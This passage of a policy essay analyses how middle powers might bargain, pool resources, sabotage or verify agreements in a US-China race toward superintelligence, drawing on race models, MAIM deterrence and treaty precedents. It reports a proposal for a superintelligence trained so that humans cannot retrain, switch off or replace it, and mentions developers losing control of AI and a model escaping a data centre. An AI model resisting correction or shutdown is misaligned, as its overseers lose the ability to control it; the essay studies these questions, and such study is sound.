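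Forethought's strategy would provoke the strongest response because it includes a threat to supply China. That threat is also hard to make believable, since Taiwan would be turning to the country that claims its territory, and Japan to the country it most fears. South Korea could more plausibly sell memory to China, but it relies on American troops. In the bargaining model, an outside option adds leverage only if the other side thinks you might use it, so the threat is weakest for the countries whose chips and memory matter most. Forethought accepts that the idea is far outside current politics.

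A country that rents data centres to American labs has a less hostile form of protection. Leicht hopes that companies such as Nvidia and Anthropic would lobby Washington to protect their investments abroad. They would have a motive, and their lobbying may shorten a cut-off, but it is unlikely to prevent one. Anthropic had to obey the June order even though it hurt its business, and no contract with a foreign government would have changed that.

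Brookings expects Washington to respond to modular sovereignty with conditions on processor licences, stricter cloud contracts, pressure through security ties and possibly chip tariffs. Brookings recommends stockpiling processors and designing software that can move between clouds. These measures would give countries more time, but a stockpile loses much of its value once a better generation of processors arrives.

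Washington already shows some signs of hostility to independent groups. In its draft letter on Pax Silica, the State Department objects to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own" and, as Brookings points out, never mentions China. Washington could make the same objection to a group formed by its own allies. Brookings advises those allies not to use their memory chips or lithography machines as a threat. Following that advice would make retaliation less likely, but the allies would give up their best means of resisting it.

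Brokers provoke less anger, but they depend on permission. Washington replaced the exemptions for South Korea's factories in China with annual licences. Tran also counts South Korea's place in the top tier of the AI Diffusion Rule as partial protection from export controls, but that rule lasted only four months.

### How soon could the leaders find a substitute?

The main danger for anyone who owns a bottleneck is that others will find or build a substitute. Leicht warns that the United States will rebuild industrial capacity at home unless allied factories become too good to replace. He wants those factories to install more sensors and change their products faster, so that American labs can work closely with them. He also wants governments to block some foreign takeovers, because a country that sells a robotics factory for a few billion dollars might lose its best source of income in an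 AI-driven economy.

AI could shorten the time it takes to develop a substitute for a chokepoint technology. Designing a rival to ASML's best machine might take human engineers more than a decade, but nobody knows how long it would take with AI that could do most of the research. Factories would still have to make and test the parts. A chokepoint that relies on secret know-how is therefore probably less secure than one that relies on scarce materials or years of physical construction.

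Forethought recommends that allies adopt a lot of AI, so that American companies would lose more by cutting them off. But the customer would usually lose more than the supplier. One mid-sized country might provide only a few per cent of a large American lab's revenue, so heavy use of one supplier's models would weaken most countries' bargaining position.

Caffarra's related objection, in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), is mainly that Europeans are being told to offer almost anything for frontier models, including energy and permitting incentives for American cloud companies. *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026) argues that tying Europe's industry to American labs would only increase the labs' hold over it. This is a good reason to negotiate before integrating, because a manufacturer that has already put its machines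 and data on one company's platform has much less to bargain with.

Countries that pool their capacity face a different problem with substitutes, because a shared European and Japanese model would have to compete with nearly free Chinese ones. Selling mainly to hospitals and power grids, as Brookings advises, could sustain an industry, but it wouldn't make the United States or China need them.

The United States and China have little need for a broker when they are willing to talk, as they were when they agreed on a channel for AI incidents. A neutral country would be more useful if they signed a treaty that neither trusted the other to keep. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a roughly $10 million call for research proposals, lists checking such agreements as a possible role for middle powers. That role depends on both countries wanting an agreement.

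### Can these countries act together?

guywj describes a proposal by Judith Dada, published in the Economist after the June cut-off, for a coalition that would bargain with everything its members control. It would combine Dutch lithography, Korean memory, Japanese chipmaking equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British expertise. Each chokepoint is fragile alone, but together they might be enough to secure access to American models.

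How much countries gain by bargaining together depends on whether their supplies can replace each other. If two countries sell the same thing, Washington can play them off against each other until neither earns much more than it would without a deal, so they would gain a lot by negotiating jointly. But American AI needs both Dutch machines and Korean memory, and losing either would be enough to hold it back, so withholding both wouldn't do much more damage than withholding one. A coalition of such suppliers would mainly help them withstand retaliation, since they could share the losses and Washington would have to punish several allies at once.

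Washington could tempt the coalition's members away one by one, as it could with an allied frontier project. The first to defect would probably get the best terms, and losing Seoul or The Hague would remove the coalition's strongest source of leverage, which is chips. Without them, Canada's energy and Germany's data would give it little leverage. *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), Gideon Rachman's column in The Straits Times, argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that AI will make this worse. That dependence gives them a reason to want a coalition but also makes each afraid to join first.

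Modular sovereignty relies on joint action more than any other strategy does. Brookings contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European attempt to create a shared cloud and data system. Airbus was a company with a balance sheet and binding orders from customers. Gaia-X had a standards association and little money, and no single organisation was responsible for delivering a product. It never produced a rival to the American cloud companies.

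Brookings' most practical suggestion is to use money that governments already spend. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and construction each year, compared with the €10 billion in public money for AI gigafactories. If 1% of those purchases went to shared AI systems, suppliers would have €20 billion a year in orders. But those systems might be worse or more expensive than American ones, and trade rules limit how far governments can favour one another's companies.

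Smaller groups may be easier to hold together. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, favours partnerships among a few countries with complementary strengths. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes growing interest in cooperation and argues that Britain should help lead it. Britain has the expertise but would find it awkward to organise resistance to the United States, which supplies its missiles.

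A country can pursue Leicht's bottleneck strategy or Tran's brokerage strategy without a coalition, which is a large advantage. Whether it could carry out Forethought's plan alone depends on the country. Taiwan or South Korea could make a serious threat alone, but Britain could not.

### Promises that a superintelligent power need not keep

All these bargains involve giving something now for something later, which creates what the American political scientist James Fearon described in 1995 as a commitment problem. If one side expects to become much stronger, it can't credibly promise to keep treating the weaker side well, because nobody will be able to hold it to the promise. Even if the promise is sincere today, the weaker side has reason to doubt it, and perhaps to act before the balance shifts.

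Britain had a similar experience with nuclear weapons. British scientists helped the United States build the atomic bomb, and in 1944 Roosevelt promised Churchill that the two countries would keep collaborating after the war. Roosevelt died in 1945, and the next year Congress banned the sharing of nuclear secrets, apparently without most of its members knowing about the promise. Britain regained full cooperation only in 1958, after testing its own hydrogen bomb. Few middle powers could regain access to an AI partnership this way, because most have no realistic prospect of building comparable AI themselves.

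Superintelligence would make the problem much worse. Forethought imagines a United States that produces 99% of the world's output. Such a country would no longer need Korean memory, German factories or a Singaporean auditor, so it would have no practical reason to keep its agreements about them.

One of Forethought's answers is to give allies kill switches for American data centres. If Washington cut off their access to AI after they had supplied the chips, the allies could destroy the data centres. This threat would enforce the deal even if the two sides didn't trust each other. But Washington would have to accept the switches while it was still weak enough to need the deal, and a superintelligence might find a way to disable them. Using one would also be an attack on a nuclear power, and the allies would have to convince Washington that they would take that risk over access to software.

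The other answer is to build the promise into the AI by training superintelligence to refuse to attack or subjugate other countries. Washington would give up little that it wants, since it could still grow rich and defend itself. But Forethought acknowledges that the promise binds only if Americans can't retrain the AI, switch it off or replace it with a more obedient one, which means permanently handing over military and political power to a machine. The promise would also be hard to check, because an inspector would have to judge whether the AI could withstand every attempt by humans and other AIs to overrule it. Forethought compares this to predicting the winner of a civil war.

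None of the other strategies solves the commitment problem by itself, though they are less vulnerable to it if the strongest AI never gives anyone a decisive strategic advantage. A pooled system would keep running after a broken promise because its members would own it. A bottleneck, while it lasts, gives Washington a reason to cooperate. A broker has the weakest protection, because a dominant power doesn't need anyone to mediate with a rival it has already beaten.

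A government can reduce the risk by asking for things it can keep, such as processors on its own soil or a factory, rather than pledges of future supply or letters of intent. It can also deliver its own side of the deal in stages, sending each new shipment of memory or machines only after another delivery from Washington. Chatham House warns that junior partners have little room for manoeuvre if a superpower's priorities shift, and staged exchange at least limits what they lose when that happens. Staged exchange can't secure them a say over superintelligence, because the leader would have to honour the most important part of that promise after it had stopped needing anything in return.

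## Do more participants make the race safer or more dangerous?

More developers racing towards superintelligence would probably make the race more dangerous, but few third countries would be developers. Most would be suppliers, allies, saboteurs or treaty partners. Their effect on safety depends mainly on how they change the gap between the United States and China and each side's fear that the other will win. They could do the most good by helping to police an agreement to limit AI development, but Washington and Beijing have not yet made one.

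### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster for everyone.

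A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and enmity are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Both start with complete safety, so each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, a gain of 0.01. The cut also adds a 1% risk of disaster, but only if that team wins, so the expected loss is 0.005 and the team benefits from making the cut.

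The other team reasons the same way, and both keep cutting until safety reaches 0.5. At that point a win is worth only half as much, so another cut would lose them as much as it gains. The race now has a 50% chance of disaster, and both teams are worse off than if they had stayed at complete safety.

A third team makes this worse. Each team has only a one-in-three chance of winning, so the precautions it drops are less likely to matter, and all three cut their safety to 0.33. The table gives the probability of disaster in other cases, calculated from the paper's formulas with µ set to 1.

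| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Enmity between teams matters as much as the number of teams. Five teams with an enmity of 0.5 are safer than three with an enmity of 1, regardless of how much information the teams have.

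More surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. Take two teams with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 and an enmity of 1. If neither team knows either capability, the stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.5. If each knows only its own, the stronger team wins with 0.4. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team can take precautions only up to the size of its lead, so its safety level falls to 0.2.

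Extra teams make a disaster less likely if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. With µ at 10 and an enmity of 1, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody knows the real values of µ or enmity. Different assumptions can also reverse a model's conclusion. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players keep racing however large the possible catastrophe is. That makes sense if the disaster would hit the loser as hard as the winner, because coming second then offers no protection. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds instead that a moratorium can be in a country's self-interest, provided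 that the country would lose more from catastrophe than it would gain from supremacy.

### Does the model apply to suppliers and allies?

The model does not include suppliers. In it, the effect of adding a team depends on whether the teams are governments or companies. If they are governments, adding a third raises the risk in the first column of the table from 50% to 67%. If they are companies, there are already several in the United States alone, and adding a European lab to five existing ones would raise the risk only from 80% to 83%.

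A newcomer could still do harm if it was unusually reckless. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aiming at AGI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. They warn of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor decides the outcome for everyone. If each capable developer had a 5% chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 10% with two developers and 40% with ten. Most of those 72 projects could never have afforded frontier AI, though, so the supply of chips limits this danger for now.

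Suppliers affect the race in the model by changing the teams' capabilities. In the example with public capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, if South Korean memory sales raised the weaker side's capability to 0.7, the leader's safety would fall from 0.2 to 0.1. If the Netherlands instead stopped servicing the weaker side's machines and that side's capability fell to 0.4, the leader's safety would rise to 0.4. In the model, export controls therefore make the race safer when they hold back whoever is behind.

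This conclusion depends on the model's assumptions that the losing side can't attack the winner and that each side is a single team. But an American lead over China doesn't give OpenAI a lead over Anthropic or Google. Unless the US government made American companies slow down together, they could use up the time gained from the lead racing one another.

Allies could also raise or lower enmity. Rival blocs probably raise it, because Beijing has more to fear from an American victory if China's neighbours have all helped bring it about. A believable promise that the winner would show restraint should lower it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that the United States could make preventive war less likely by showing that it would not trample other countries if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. How Washington treats weak allies now is some evidence of how it would treat a defeated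 rival, so the June 2026 cut-off is unlikely to reassure Beijing.

### The Vassal's Wager

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) is much more pessimistic about third countries. It assumes that no international agreement prevents dangerous AI development, and concentrates on scenarios in which AI progresses quickly and automates AI research. As in the dominance doctrine, the leader then pulls further and further ahead. Under these assumptions, a superpower race has three likely outcomes:

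- One superpower gains permanent dominance over everyone else.
- A superpower that is about to lose attacks the leader's AI programme, which starts a major war.
- The developers lose control of their AI, and humanity dies out or permanently loses power.

The paper accepts that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower by withholding supplies, but expects the superpowers to build their own supply chains within a few years. A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but the threat would be hard to believe because nobody could say exactly which training run would trigger it, and there would be no smaller steps to take before a catastrophic response.

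That leaves a strategy the paper calls the Vassal's Wager, in which a country allies itself with one superpower and hopes that it wins. For the wager to succeed, that superpower must build the decisive AI first, keep control of it, avoid a war with its rival, and then respect the ally's sovereignty when nothing forces it to. If each of these four conditions had a 70% chance of being met and they were independent, the wager would have only a 24% chance of success.

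A neutral country isn't much safer, though. It doesn't need a particular side to win, but it still needs the winner to keep control, avoid war and leave it alone. With the same invented numbers, the chance of all three is 34%. The winner may also treat a bystander worse than an ally. The better argument against the wager is that it speeds up the race. Each ally that gives its patron chips, data centres and political support makes the patron more confident and its rival more afraid.

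The paper may also underestimate the value of delay. In a race that lasts five years, a delay of a few years could be long enough to negotiate a treaty. The paper's conclusions depend heavily on AI speeding up AI research. It doesn't offer detailed forecasts for a world in which progress levels off, but it still predicts that middle powers will lose influence if companies in the superpowers automate much of their economies.

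### Deterrence by sabotage

A government that expected to lose might try to stop the race instead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think this prospect could prevent anyone from racing for dominance. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that bids for an AI monopoly should expect its rivals to disable the project, and so should not try. They describe five levels of escalation:

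1. Spies find out what the rival is building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil the training, so that the finished model performs badly.
3. Cyberattacks openly disable a data centre's cooling or power.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy data centres or power plants.
5. The attacker threatens or attacks things that have nothing to do with AI.

They don't think a developer could hide from this. A deep underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. To keep deterrence stable, they want governments to make the levels of escalation clear, build large data centres far from cities, and let inspectors distinguish ordinary AI services from dangerous projects.

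*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that a regime based on the threat of sabotage is stable only if each side has enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them. But in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, visibility also leads to war, because the losing side can see that its last chance to act has come. Greater visibility therefore prevents a war if the leader stops when a rival threatens it, but may start one if the leader carries on.

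Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts rough odds on this, assuming that the United States is ahead and China is the attacker:

- a 70% chance that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless
- a 60% chance that, if so, it attacks AI projects enough to delay them by at least six months
- a 60% chance that the United States then backs down and doesn't risk a world war

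Multiplying these estimates gives about 25%, so deterrence by sabotage is possible but far from the default that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. The estimates are personal judgements, and they aren't fully independent, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

Both sides have some historical support. States have often sabotaged enemies' weapons programmes, from Allied raids on Nazi Germany's nuclear project to the Stuxnet attack on Iran. Attacking a major power is riskier. American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but the United States had not attacked by the time China tested its first bomb in 1964. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a government would go to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless computer research, especially if its leaders regarded superintelligence as science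 fiction. They add that a government might take the risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

### Which countries could threaten sabotage?

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a project to fail if even one rival finds it unacceptable. Each new country with the means to attack could therefore stop a reckless project, but it could also stop a careful one or start a war by mistake. The table shows what each of the seven countries could do.

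| Country | Hidden sabotage | Physical attack on a leader's home data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Skilled hackers and agents, usable against either leader | Could reach both, at the risk of nuclear retaliation |
| Iran | Some ability against poorly protected systems | Out of range of the United States and most of China |
| India | Some cyber ability, mostly useful against China | Its longest-range missiles could reach all of China |
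| Taiwan | Could tamper with chips during manufacture | Could reach parts of China, but would invite invasion |
| South Korea | Could tamper with memory chips | Could reach parts of eastern China |
| Japan | Still building up its cyber forces | Could reach parts of eastern China |
| Australia | Has good intelligence and cyber forces that work closely with American ones | Little ability so far |

Of the seven countries, only Russia could seriously threaten to attack AI projects in both the United States and China. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to carry out such a threat, because it has no other way to compete in AI. India, the only other nuclear power among the seven, would risk its survival by attacking Chinese data centres, and the United States would have more reason to fear the Chinese project. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Australia would be very unlikely to attack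 American AI while they relied on American protection. They might help the United States attack Chinese AI, so most of the seven would strengthen the American threat without adding to China's.

Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf showed that a weaker state may attack AI infrastructure for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Sam Winter-Levy expects more such attacks as AI becomes more important, according to Fortune (2026). But The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's website, notes that cloud systems spread over several sites kept running. Spreading work over several sites protects a bank's website better than a frontier training run, which usually needs a huge number of processors working closely together.

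Extra saboteurs also make it harder to know who is responsible for an attack. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, which makes sabotage harder to detect. If an American run collapsed during a crisis, officials might suspect China when the cause was Russia or a software bug. Cold War strategists worried about "catalytic war", in which a third country deliberately provokes two great powers into fighting. Russia could be tempted to try this, since it would gain if the United States and China damaged each other's AI, though a nuclear war between them would be disastrous for Russia too.

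### What simulation games can show

War games are one way to study a crisis that has never happened. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments such as the United States and China or companies such as Google and Baidu. They choose what to research, how much to spend on safety and whether to cooperate, and facilitators decide what happens next.

In 43 games over four years, the facilitators observed that races tended to make the simulated world less stable. Players often stole from or sabotaged one another, and they had trouble keeping the international agreements they made. Good endings usually needed cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete.

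Games provide useful evidence about how agreements might break down. A player who signs a safety pact in one round and then discovers a rival's secret project may understand the problem better than someone who has only read about it. Games can also reveal gaps in a plan, such as no rule in a treaty for who inspects the data centres.

Games can't show how likely any outcome is. If most of them ended in disaster, that might reflect the rules, the facilitators or the kind of person who volunteers to play. Players also know that nobody will die or lose an election, so they may take risks that real leaders would avoid.

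The games show even less about third countries, which usually have no player. In the session TIME described, no player decided how Taiwan would respond to the growing risk of an invasion. A game with players for South Korea, the Netherlands and India could at least test whether suppliers would stick together when the United States offered one of them a better deal.

### Is a clear lead safer than a balance?

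Some people think third countries should help one side get far ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment to work on safety. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. On this view, a supplier that helps China catch up makes everyone less safe, even if it sees itself as neutral.

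Armstrong and colleagues' model supports part of this, since a leader with a bigger lead takes more precautions. But Rendall and colleagues raise several objections:

- China might attack before the United States could use its advantage.
- Washington might not spend its lead on safety. The Trump administration wants AI dominance and has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would share human goals.
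- An American monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator in the United States.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. If winning would bring as large an advantage as the race's supporters think, a rival has good reason to stop them from winning. A lead is therefore safest when the rival doesn't think it will be decisive, but a lead is also worth least in that case.

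Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that developing AGI faster could make relations between the powers more stable. A shorter race would give a nervous rival less time to attack, but it would also leave less time to make the AI safe.

Forethought lists more war, more racing and weaker control over technologies such as biological weapons among the possible harms of stronger middle powers. Warning those countries about superintelligence could also speed up its development. But a world with several strong states would not depend on a single political system working well, and the middle powers might press the United States and China to slow down.

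A moderate American lead over China is probably safer than an exact tie, because neither side would have to abandon precautions to stay in the race and China would still have reason to hope. But supplier countries can't control the gap precisely. Export controls take years to have their full effect, and nobody knows in advance how large a gap would frighten Beijing into attacking. Without an agreement between the United States and China, third countries can't rely on adjusting the gap to keep the race safe.

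### Checking an agreement

If the United States and China agreed not to train AI above some limit, each would want proof that the other was complying. Neither would want the other's inspectors in its best laboratories, but both might more easily accept inspectors from other countries. The United Nations' nuclear agency already sends inspectors of many nationalities to nuclear sites, and dozens of countries host the stations that monitor for secret nuclear tests.

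Chip suppliers could help find undeclared AI processors in a way that ordinary inspectors couldn't. TSMC knows roughly how many AI processors it has made, and SK Hynix and Samsung know how much high-bandwidth memory they have sold. Each type of processor needs a known number of memory stacks, so inspectors could check the two sets of records against each other. If the records implied a million processors and a country had declared only 700,000, inspectors would know to look for the rest.

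This method would work much better for the United States than for China. China gets many of its processors from smugglers, and Huawei increasingly relies on Chinese factories. ASML's service records might give a rough idea of what those factories could produce, but Beijing is unlikely to trust a count that exposes its industry to a company under American pressure. China might more readily accept inspectors from Singapore, India or Brazil, but they would need access to Chinese factories.

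Armstrong and colleagues' finding about knowledge also suggests that inspectors might encourage both sides to cut corners if they revealed that the two were nearly level. It would be safer for inspectors to report only whether each side had kept to the limit. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could do this by examining code at the site and giving a simple verdict, without passing on secrets. They call this speculative but increasingly plausible. Both governments would have to trust the AI that did the checking.

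Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. Counting chips might therefore make an agreement enforceable for some years but not forever.

### Withholding chips from a violator

If inspectors found a violation, suppliers could stop selling to the country responsible. If suppliers adopted this rule before anyone broke the agreement, it would apply to both sides, which should look less hostile than joining one side's embargo. It would also let suppliers use their leverage for more than bargaining for access to models.

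However, an embargo would come too late to stop a forbidden model already in training. The threat of one would work better earlier, when a developer still needed more processors for its next data centre.

The punishment would also be uneven. American companies would have more to lose, because China already gets few of the newest chips. To punish China, suppliers would have to threaten to withhold things it can still get, such as older lithography machines and maintenance. And Taiwan could hardly punish the United States while relying on it for protection.

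Some researchers have proposed that middle powers form a coalition to do this before either superpower agrees. Members would ban trade in AI hardware and services with countries that pursued dangerous research, then impose wider sanctions. The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population.

The population threshold would be harder to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia produce about a quarter of the world's output but have only about 9% of its people. India has nearly 18%, so its membership would put the coalition over both thresholds. That would give India more influence over the race than its share of compute suggests. But by joining, India would risk the access to American models and investment that it has spent years seeking.

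### Joining a treaty between the two powers

Third countries would have an easier task if Washington and Beijing agreed first. The two have taken small steps. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that their September agreement included regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI as well as the channel for incidents. It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Other countries are not included, even though a dangerous model could escape from a data centre in Malaysia or Abu Dhabi.

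If a treaty covered only the United States and China, a developer could move a forbidden project to a country that hadn't signed. The US government could prevent this in data centres that American companies own, but elsewhere the treaty would need the cooperation of the countries that host data centres and supply chips.

The closest precedent is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union largely drafted together despite the Cold War. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them. In return, they got help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. The treaty helped limit the number of nuclear states, but India refused to sign what it considered an unequal bargain and later built a bomb.

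An AI treaty could face the same objection if it let the United States and China keep the best models and required other countries to stop developing them. Guaranteeing those countries access to safe models and a share in running the inspections would make the treaty fairer. But each extra demand would make it harder to negotiate, so the United States and China would probably need to agree on the main limits before inviting anyone else.

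Neither government is close to this. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if proposals for international control fail. Britain, Canada and Singapore could contribute without waiting for a treaty or threatening anyone's chip supply. Joint research would not stop a country determined to race, but it would make the winner more likely to know how to build the AI safely.
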